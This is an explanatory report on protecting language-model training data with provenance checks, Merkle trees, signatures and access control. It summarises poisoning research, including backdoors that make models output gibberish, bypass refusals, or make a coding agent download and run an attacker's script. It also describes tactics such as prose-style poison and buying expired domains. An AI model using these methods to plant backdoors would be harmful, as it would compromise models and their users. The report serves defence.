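# Securing training data: provenance verification, poison detection and access control

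## How training data reaches a model and where it can be tampered with

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers collect these into a training corpus, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit that data. For a large language model, the corpus runs to billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from the public web. Developers then add smaller, more carefully chosen sets that teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or operate software. Nobody reads all of this data, so anyone who can slip records into the corpus has some influence over the model. Securing training data means limiting that influence to people who are authorised to have it.

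Data poisoning means adding or altering training records so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Some poisoning only makes a model worse, but much of the research on language models concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase or other pattern. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers do not know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it. Further training may not remove them either, and Microsoft cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety-training methods failed to do so.

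Defenders can use cryptography to check where data came from, screen it statistically for malicious records, and control access to where it is stored. Each defense works at only some points on the data's route to the model, so this report describes the route first.

### From a web page to a training run

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that turns requests into terminal commands. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, their paper, lists every dataset used to train it. The largest by far was FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web text. They used 100 billion tokens of it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. They used seven more datasets in the later stages, together called post-training.

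FineWeb's text comes from ordinary websites. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies web pages and publishes the copies. FineWeb's curators filter these and publish the result, which developers download. The people who can add or change text during collection are therefore the site's owner, anyone the site allows to comment or edit, possibly a stranger who bought the domain after it lapsed, and the staff of each organisation that republishes the text. If a developer buys data instead, different people can tamper with it, but not many fewer, because the vendor has employees and subcontractors, and somebody holds the password to its delivery account.

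Downloaded data is often stored in a data lake, a large shared store of raw and processed files that many tools read. Data lakes are usually built on cloud object storage. The program that fetched the data can write to this storage, as can storage administrators and any processing job that a team set up with broad permissions and never retired. Cloud storage checks the credential used for a write, but not whether the change makes sense.

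Cleaning and labelling then produce new copies. Scripts strip out markup, drop duplicates and discard pages that score badly on a quality measure, so anyone who can edit a script can alter the data without opening a data file. Labelling adds new records, as people write model answers or mark which of two answers they prefer. Other models write records too. A team may record a strong model working in a software environment and train a weaker one on the recordings. Anyone who controls a file or web page in that environment can then influence the training data.

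Next, someone chooses the files for the training set and sets their proportions and order. For supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates worked examples, Hu and colleagues mixed 135,274 examples, half about terminal commands and half general, and added about 15,000 on safety. One published set of code-assistant conversations supplied 12,000 examples, about 9% of the main mix. By doubling that source's weight in the configuration file, an engineer would roughly double the model's exposure to anything hidden in it without changing any of the published records.

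Finally, a loading program reads the files, converts the text into numbered tokens, packs these into fixed-length sequences (4,096 tokens for this agent's pretraining) and feeds them to the processors. Teams commonly save the converted files to avoid repeating the work. Anyone with write access to that saved copy, or to the loader's code, can still change the data the model trains on. This stage is attractive to attackers because people cannot read the converted files directly and most checks have already run.

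All of this concerns integrity, which means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. Confidentiality means that nobody has read or copied it without authorisation, and a measure that protects one may do nothing for the other. Disk encryption, for example, can keep a thief from reading a stolen disk, but it does not stop an employee with write access from altering the data. A public corpus such as FineWeb is not confidential, but its integrity matters to everyone who trains on it. A breach of confidentiality can still threaten integrity, because an attacker who can read a developer's filtering code can write poison that passes the filter.

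### Four attackers

The first attacker is an outsider who publishes text on the web and hopes that a crawler collects it. They have no access to the developer's systems, know little about the model and cannot choose where in the corpus the text ends up. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.13% of the text an attacker plants in website comments reaches the final corpus. To get *n* documents into the corpus, the attacker must try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the probability of inclusion, so 250 documents require about 192,000 pages. Graf and colleagues put the requirement at between 100,000 and 1 million pages and consider that feasible with automated commenting.

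A malicious or compromised supplier can tamper with training data much more easily. Suppliers include dataset publishers, labelling firms and file-hosting platforms. It makes little difference to the customer whether the supplier is dishonest or an intruder has taken over an honest one. In either case, the attacker writes complete records in the format the model will learn from and delivers them through a channel the developer has chosen to trust.

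An insider is an employee or contractor with legitimate access to the developer's systems. Depending on the job, an insider may be able to alter stored files, cleaning scripts, data mixture settings and the logs that would record those changes. Insiders also know which checks run and when.

An outsider who steals credentials gains an insider's permissions, perhaps through a phished password or an access key that a programmer left in a public code repository. The thief can do only what that one account allows, and usually knows less than an insider about what normal activity looks like. The owner can also cancel the credential once somebody notices the theft.

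### How much poison an attack needs

The threat attackers pose depends on how many records they must plant. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, for example 0.1%. If that assumption were right, larger models would be harder to poison, because the corpus grows with the model and 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

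*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

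The "denial-of-service" backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. To test for the backdoor, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the continuations. They considered an increase of 50 enough to indicate visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not succeed.

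The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is about one token in 14,000 in the smallest corpus and about one in 620,000 in the largest. The last column below shows how many documents of this length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of each corpus.

| Training corpus | Model | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
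| 6 billion tokens | 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 0.007% | about 3,600 |
| 12 billion tokens | 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that dilution did not help because larger models see more clean text but also learn from fewer examples. The team then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of an open 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch (the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment), perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate adjustments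 to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed varied with how the poison had been inserted, but the team had too few runs to say why.

The number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack worked in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The team saw similar results when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, although the team notes that the practicality of this route has been studied less than that of poisoning through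 the web.

The 250-document result was for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish on command, which is a nuisance but does not steal information. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

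Experiments by Hu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, suggest that this reservation was right. They planted a far more harmful behaviour, in which an agent given a request that mentions a file path containing the word "anthropic" issues a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. They poisoned only the pretraining corpus and kept all later training clean. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, and on 50.9% of single tries. Its scores on ordinary tasks matched those of an unpoisoned model. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as a note on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact instead of imitating the attack. Poison written as sample conversations reached only 3.2%.

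With 250 documents, however, the attack failed completely in all five runs, across three model sizes. With 2,500, the best result was 1.4%, for a different trigger, a rare string of punctuation. These documents were short, about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them hold roughly as much text as the 250 in the earlier study of the gibberish backdoor. Even with that much text, the harmful backdoor had very little effect. It is unclear from these runs whether the complexity of the behaviour or the clean post-training was responsible. The results also don't fit well with the idea that an attack needs a constant number of documents, since 50,000 gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter one that had seen more clean text. But these were single runs, and results at the higher dose varied a good deal from one run to the next.

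In fine-tuning, adding clean data can weaken a backdoor, but only if the attacker has inserted barely enough poisoned examples to create it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to answer in German when a prompt opened with a particular name. With 100,000 clean examples, one 8-billion-parameter model learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Other experiments varied the amount of clean data. A batch of size *B* drawn from *n* poisoned and *c* clean examples contains *Bn*/(*n* + *c*) poisoned ones on average. With a batch size of 128 and 500 poisoned examples, this average falls below one when the whole set exceeds 64,000 examples, and adding clean data beyond that point weakened the backdoor. With 1,500 poisoned examples, adding clean data did not weaken it. Peak success stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean examples,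 when the average batch contained 0.48 poisoned ones.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a simplified mathematical setting in which the amount of data changes how poison acts. Each of *D* training samples affects one of *P* coordinates, chosen at random, and a fraction *ε* of the samples are poisoned, so a coordinate receives *Dε*/*P* poisoned samples on average. If *D* is vastly larger than *P*, every coordinate receives many clean and many poisoned samples, and random variation averages out. If *D* and *P* grow in proportion and *ε* is small, most coordinates receive no poisoned samples and a few receive one. Real language models differ greatly from this setting, but it is a reason not to expect one rule to hold at every scale.

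The risk to a defender depends on the attacker's access to the data. At the odds Graf and colleagues measured, an outsider would have to post about 385 million comments to get half a million documents into the training data, while a supplier could include them in the delivery. The threat may also grow, because in experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack at a fixed 0.1% poisoning rate became more effective with each increase in model size.

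### Poisoned datasets for coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published on November 12, 2026, examines attacks that come through a supplier, focusing on the supply chain for post-training and the coding agents that post-training produces. It reports that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a partly or fully trained model) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's code runs on someone else's machine, and to other malicious activity. A coding agent runs commands as part of its normal work, so a backdoor in it can act directly, while one in a chatbot could only print text.

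*Kerkoporta* (2026), an attack on the same kind of agent, illustrates how many inputs such a supply chain can have. The researchers recorded a 122-billion-parameter model solving problems from a set of about 15,000 coding tasks, then used the recordings to fine-tune models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. A second phase used 100 to 200 tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for solving a task. A developer could obtain the tasks, the recordings or the starting model from somebody else. The starting model poses a particular problem because a developer who builds on another organisation's checkpoint inherits the effects of training data that they may not be able to inspect.

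Hashes and signatures can show whether data is what somebody vouched for, so they can detect a file that an intruder swapped on a supplier's server or in the data lake. They don't help when the person who vouched was dishonest, or when the poison was already on the web page before anyone signed anything. In those cases the developer has to screen the data for signs of malice, and the prose documents of Hu and colleagues show very few. Access control limits who can change the data. It cannot keep poison off the public web, but it restricts what an insider or a thief can reach, and after an incident it narrows the search to the accounts that had write permission.

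## Hashes, Merkle trees and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number called its hash or digest. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is one sentence or a terabyte of web text. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. A developer can record the digest of a dataset on delivery, compute it again just before training and compare the two.

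The comparison is only useful if an attacker cannot make a different file with the same digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two properties that a hash function needs. Preimage resistance means that it is hard to find an input that produces a given digest. For SHA-256, this would take about 2^256 guesses. Collision resistance means that it is hard to find any two inputs that share a digest, which takes about 2^128 guesses because any matching pair will do. Collision resistance matters most when the attacker writes the data. A dishonest supplier who could find collisions could prepare a clean file and a poisoned file with the same digest, submit the clean one for inspection and deliver the other.

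SHA-256 processes its input in order, 64 bytes at a time, and mixes each block with the result so far, so a single digest of a whole corpus cannot be computed in parallel. If the digest later fails to match, the developer knows that something changed but not which record, and correcting one record means hashing the whole corpus again. A Merkle tree avoids these problems by hashing the records separately and then combining the hashes in pairs.

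### Building a tree over eight records

A toy rule can show the structure of a Merkle tree, since SHA-256 is too laborious to work out on paper. In this example, the parent of two neighbouring values *a* and *b* is the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*, and the leaves of the tree are the hashes of eight records: 12, 45, 07, 88, 31, 64, 90 and 23. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so its parent is 51. The other pairs give 37, 41 and 31. Pairing those four values gives 12 and 40, and pairing these gives 16, the single value at the top of the tree, called the root.

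Now an attacker edits record 3, and its hash changes from 07 to 58. The changed values are in bold.

| Level | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 12, 45, 07, 88, 31, 64, 90, 23 | 12, 45, **58**, 88, 31, 64, 90, 23 |
| Parents of two records | 51, 37, 41, 31 | 51, **90**, 41, 31 |
| Parents of four records | 12, 40 | **83**, 40 |
| Root | 16 | **29** |

The edit changes one value at each level and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. A developer who recorded the root as 16 and now gets 29 knows that the data has changed. With a copy of the old tree, the developer can also trace the differences down to record 3.

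The toy rule has the right structure but is not secure. The attacker could also alter record 4 so that its hash becomes 09. Then 3 × 58 + 7 × 9 = 237, the parent is 37 again, and the root is back to 16. The attacker can find 09 with one line of algebra. In a real tree, the collision resistance of SHA-256 makes this attack computationally infeasible.

A developer can also use a Merkle tree to prove, with little data and computation, that one record belongs to a dataset. Suppose an auditor has only the root, 16, and receives record 3 together with the values 88, 51 and 40. The auditor hashes the record to get 07, combines it with 88 to get 37, combines 51 with 37 to get 12, and combines 12 with 40 to get 16. The proof needs one value per level, which is log₂ *N*, rounded up, for *N* records. Since 2^30 is just over a billion, a proof for a billion records needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or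 960 bytes. Doubling the dataset adds 32 bytes. The auditor never sees the other records, which helps when the data is confidential, but also learns nothing about whether they are sound. To check a whole corpus before training, the developer has to hash every record and rebuild the tree.

### What to put in a leaf

A Merkle tree protects only the information that goes into its leaves, so a design that leaves out the labels won't detect changes to them. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows how much an attacker can do by changing a few labels. Dahme trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, and changed the label on 48 truck recordings from "truck" to "car". Over three training runs, the models classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks made up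 less than 3% of the recordings. In general, if a class makes up a fraction *β* of the test data, getting every example of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most *β*.

The 48 recordings were only 0.5% of the dataset, but they were about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set, so the attack was less economical than the first figure suggests. It did not touch a single audio file, however, and a tree over the audio files alone would have given exactly the expected root. Dahme therefore computes the leaf for record *i* as

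ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ∥ yᵢ ∥ hᵢ(audio) ∥ hᵢ(features))

where ∥ means joining values end to end, id is the record's identifier, y is its label, and the last two terms are hashes of the audio file and of the spectrogram computed from it. Changing a label now changes the leaf and, through it, the root. Dahme's training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if the root is wrong.

Implementations of this formula should give each field a fixed length or a clear separator. Otherwise, identifier 17 with label 3 and identifier 1 with label 73 both start with "173", so two different records could share a leaf.

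The equivalent of a label is easy to overlook in language model data. When annotators compare two model answers, the label marks the one they preferred, and an attacker can reverse it without altering any text. The settings that determine how often training draws on each source are not part of any record, so the developer has to hash the settings file as well.

### Digests that add

A Merkle root depends on the order of the records. This makes it awkward for checking data during loading, because training programs shuffle their data and often mix several suppliers' records in one batch. Lattice hashing suits this case better because it adds the hashes, which gives the same result in any order.

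The method turns each record into a list of numbers and adds the lists position by position, discarding anything that overflows. For records *M*₁ to *M*ₖ,

LtHash(*M*₁, …, *M*ₖ) = *h*(*M*₁) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

where *h* is an ordinary hash function whose output the program reads as a list of numbers, and mod *q* means keeping the remainder after division by *q*. Take *q* = 100, lists of two numbers, and three records that hash to (12, 85), (40, 30) and (77, 9). Their sum is (129, 124), which becomes (29, 24). To delete the second record, the developer subtracts (40, 30) and gets (89, 94), the same digest that the other two records give on their own. Digests of whole datasets add in the same way if the datasets have no records in common.

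Gan and Ghodsi's software library, Sentry, uses lattice hashes to check data from several suppliers. Each supplier signs one lattice digest for its dataset, and each record carries its supplier's number. As batches arrive in shuffled order, Sentry hashes the records and adds each hash to a running total for that supplier. After processing all the data, it compares the totals with the signed digests. If a total doesn't match, the developer knows whose data changed, but not which record.

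As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, Sentry hashes only a record's raw image or text, so it would miss Dahme's changed labels unless the developer also hashed the label. The totals are also complete only after the last record, when the model has already trained on the data. A language model may train on most of its pretraining corpus only once, so the developer could learn of the tampering at the end of an expensive run. The developer can avoid this by reading the data twice, first to check it and then to train.

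Lattice digests also need to be long, because somebody who can contribute many records has a much better chance of finding a combination that adds up to a chosen total than of finding a SHA-256 collision. The Facebook engineers who proposed this form of lattice hashing in 2019 used lists of 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 bytes. Sentry uses 32 numbers, or 64 bytes, which is hard to justify when an attacker can write part of the data.

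### Keys, identities and Sigstore

A published hash does not reveal tampering if an intruder on the supplier's server can replace both the dataset and the hash. Digital signatures solve this problem with a pair of keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing software hashes the data and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The intruder can still replace the dataset but cannot produce a valid signature for the new one.

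The customer now has to know that the public key really belongs to the supplier, and the supplier has to keep the private key safe for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys by relying on accounts that people and programs already have. Signing a dataset or model with it works as follows:

1. The signer, who may be a person or an automated job, logs in to an existing account. The login provider issues a token that confirms the signer's identity.
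2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that ties the key to the identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The program hashes the files and writes the names and digests into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for recording the steps of a supply chain, and a statement can also include claims about how somebody produced the files.
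4. The program signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an envelope. It adds the certificate to make a bundle, which travels with the files.
5. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public transparency log. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and its operator can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without changing a root that other people have recorded.

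The customer recomputes the digests, compares them with the statement, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. The customer must also compare the identity in the certificate with the one they expected. This step is easy to forget, but without it the other checks offer little protection, because an attacker can get a valid certificate in their own name.

An insider who can use the company's signing identity can still sign a model and release it in the company's name. The log makes that signature public, so the company will find it if somebody is monitoring the log. Sigstore's description of the log as a way to stop such releases is therefore too strong.

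### Signing every stage

A supplier's signature covers the files that the supplier delivered. As soon as the developer removes duplicates or converts the text into tokens, the files are different and the signature no longer applies to them. Dahme's answer is for each stage to sign its output before the next stage reads it. A cleaning stage, for example, would go through these steps:

1. It recomputes the root of the data it has received, checks the previous stage's signature on that root, and stops if either is wrong.
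2. It runs the cleaning script and computes the root of the result.
3. It signs a statement that contains both roots and the hashes of the script and its settings.

Signing the output root alone would detect later changes. Including the input root and the script links the stages into a chain, so an investigator can trace the training files back to the original delivery. It also exposes the substitution of an older version of the data that has a valid signature, such as one from before the developer removed some poisoned records.

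NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends much the same. The original data should be signed, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. The agencies also want a signed, append-only record of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data without leaving a trace. They recognise that developers sometimes have to delete old material, which an append-only store makes difficult. A Merkle tree partly solves this, because the developer can delete a record but keep its hash, and the root stays valid.

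Each stage needs its own signing identity. If one key signs everything, whoever steals it can alter the first stage and re-sign all the later ones. The chain also has to extend to the tokenised files that the loader reads, and the loader should hash the bytes it is about to use, because a file can be changed after an earlier check.

### Signing tools and datasets

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing tool for machine learning in April 2025. The tool hashes the files in a model's directory, lists their paths and digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes support for the hash functions SHA-256 and BLAKE2. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented the format as a separate specification,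 which lets programmers write compatible tools in other languages. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

The format does not yet officially cover datasets. Google (2025), which helped develop the tool, described them as a future goal when version 1.0 came out. Version 1.1 added support for hardware security keys in October 2025. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview from July 2026, when version 1.2 was due soon, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project's working group, said he expected to extend signing to datasets and to the instruction files that AI agents read. He thought this would need almost no new code, because the tool already treats a model as a collection of files. Only the part of the statement that gives the type of object would have to change.

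A team that does not want to wait could therefore run the tool on a directory of training data today. The signed statement would describe the data as a model, and a mismatch would identify the changed file but not the changed record, which helps little when one file holds a million records. Chuvakin (2025) raises the same question of detail in *Same same but also different*, a summary of Google's guidance on AI supply chains, asking whether provenance should record the names of datasets or individual data points. He also calls version control less mature for datasets than for code.

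Version 2 of the format first has to combine signed claims that currently each need their own file. A published model may have dozens of these claims attached, for example about its test scores or the model it derives from. The working group initially proposed a document with one signature per line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. The remaining signatures would still be valid, so the reader would not know that an inconvenient claim was missing.

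### What hashing costs

Gan and Ghodsi measured how long it takes to hash models on a workstation with a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor, 512 gigabytes of memory and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processor (GPU). The main processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their fastest GPU version of the Merkle tree was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor across the models they tried. The gain was smallest for SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it.

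The tests used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each 32 pixels square, and about 40,000 short texts from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Sentry authenticated the data up to 180 times as fast as the main processor did. Loading, checking and preparing the data together sped up much less, by up to 27 times for images and 10 times for text, and part of that gain came from moving other work, such as resizing and rotating images, to the GPU. With batches of 32 records, authentication took 41% of the total time for images on the main processor and 13% on the GPU. For text, it took 76% on the main processor and 5% on the GPU. Going from one data source to 128 added 15% to the authentication time, and checking all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds.

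These datasets are tiny. The CIFAR-10 training images total about 154 megabytes. For large text corpora, though, the slow method may already be fast enough. It hashed GPT2-XL's 8.6 gigabytes in 26 seconds, or about 330 megabytes a second. The largest corpus in the experiments by Souly and colleagues has 260 billion tokens, which would be roughly a terabyte at four bytes per token. Hashing it at that speed would take a little under an hour, and splitting it into files and hashing several at once would be faster. Training takes much longer than that, so the time required is a poor reason not to hash a text corpus once before training. GPU hashing matters more for images and video, or for a developer who wants to check every batch each time it loads.

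### Quantum computers and the lattice results

Sentry signs with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break by using Shor's algorithm to recover the private key from the public one. Hash functions are much less vulnerable. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, would reduce the work of finding a SHA-256 preimage from about 2^256 steps to 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out. A Merkle root computed today would therefore remain sound, but anyone with such a computer could forge an ECDSA signature on a different root.

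Dahme calls this threat "harvest-now, forge-later", since an attacker could collect signed records now and forge others once such a quantum computer exists. A transparency log limits the danger, because a forged record dated 2026 would have no log entry from that year, provided that someone independent had kept the log's old roots. Replacing the signature scheme is still safer, and the NSA and its partners advise developers to use quantum-resistant signatures on data for training, fine-tuning and other later stages. Dahme uses ML-DSA-65, a version of the ML-DSA standard that the US agency NIST published in 2024. Its security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve.

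In November 2026, Anthropic presented a new quantum attack on some of these problems. It applies to structured lattices, which ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation to break the current NIST standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The panel expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. On December 3, NIST (2026) published a statement on the implications of recent research for cryptographic security.

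Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not endanger NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

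The newly found weaknesses give dataset signers a reason to move away from schemes like ECDSA soon. CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that one scheme can easily replace another. All three are practical for dataset signing because one signature covers a whole corpus. A signature from ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, takes up less than five kilobytes. A developer could add a second signature from SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose security depends only on hash functions.

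### Malicious content with valid signatures

A valid signature does not show that the data is harmless. If a document was already poisoned when the publisher computed the Merkle root, it still passes every later check. Similarly, if a dataset lists web images with their hashes, an image that was malicious when the publisher hashed it will still match its hash. A signature on a dataset also does not prove that a particular model was trained on it.

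An attacker who takes over an honest signer's account can also produce valid signatures, as the Miasma worm showed. On June 1, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of Red Hat's JavaScript packages. Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence* (2026) counted 32 packages and more than 90 versions, all with authentic provenance signatures. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that the malicious code was inserted through a compromised GitHub account. There is no sign that the attack altered any training data, but it defeated the same kind of signing system that developers are now adopting for models and plan to use for datasets.

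The signatures were authentic because Red Hat's own publishing system had produced them. The SANS Internet Storm Center explains that the attacker added steps to the automated build instructions, which the system then carried out. The provenance record correctly named the company and the build system. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* reports that the attacker's changes bypassed code review and that the packages came out in two bursts, each lasting less than three minutes.

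Installing an affected package also ran a program that searched for passwords and access keys, including keys to the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, where many data lakes are stored. The program used stolen publishing rights to release more malicious packages and obtained provenance for them through Sigstore. Microsoft calls this later provenance forged, which is accurate for the content of the records, but a customer who checked only for a valid signature would probably have accepted them.

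SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how a related worm had used a different route three weeks earlier to compromise 84 package files from TanStack, a JavaScript project. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far a customer can trust the record of a software build. The attacker proposed a code change, and an unsafe setting let it run with the project's privileges. That code planted files in a cache that the release process later used. During the next release, the planted code read the project's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

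Some reports said these packages met SLSA's Build Level 3, but the build system reached only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing key. Meeting Level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache, but it would probably not have stopped Miasma, in which the attacker changed the instructions the build system was supposed to follow.

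Data pipelines can borrow defenses against both attacks. A cleaning job should not hold its own signing key, because malicious code in the job could then sign arbitrary data. A separate service can compute the Merkle root and sign it instead. A second person should approve any change to the cleaning script or its settings, and the signing service should refuse to sign the output of a script without that approval. SLSA also suggests that independent parties rebuild software from the same source and compare the results. A developer could similarly run the same cleaning script on separate machines and compare the Merkle roots, provided the script gives identical output every time. This comparison can detect tampering on one of the machines, but not poison in the original web pages, which every run would preserve.

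Monitoring can catch some of the rest. The runs that published the malicious TanStack packages had ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A data team could likewise look for signatures that do not match a scheduled job. If an account is found to be compromised, the transparency log lists what it signed and when, and the input roots in later statements identify every dataset the team built from those files.

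## Data collected from the open web

A hash check compares a file with an earlier version that somebody has vouched for, but data from the open web often has no such version. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from whoever controls those addresses at the time. Other datasets are periodic snapshots of sites that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia. The publisher can hash a snapshot, but the snapshot may contain a malicious edit that moderators removed minutes later. Raw crawls such as Common Crawl copy billions of pages that nobody has vouched for.

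Some publishers of image datasets distribute lists of image addresses instead of the images because storing the images is expensive and republishing them could infringe copyright or expose private pictures. LAION-5B, for example, pairs about five billion image addresses with captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit both lists and snapshots to get poison into a dataset. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker could do this and studied the poison's effects. In the first attack, split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it, so that later downloaders get different content. In the second, frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a malicious edit just before a scheduled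 snapshot, so that the snapshot keeps it after the edit is reverted.

### Split-view poisoning through expired domains

The holder of a web domain pays to register it for a limited period, and if the payments stop, anyone else can register it. The new holder then controls what every address on the domain serves, including addresses that a dataset listed years ago.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) for $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought.

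| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of expired domains, but large recent ones offer an attacker far more images. COYO-700M was vulnerable when it was released. Its publishers took nearly a year to build it, and some of the domains they listed early on had lapsed by the time they finished.

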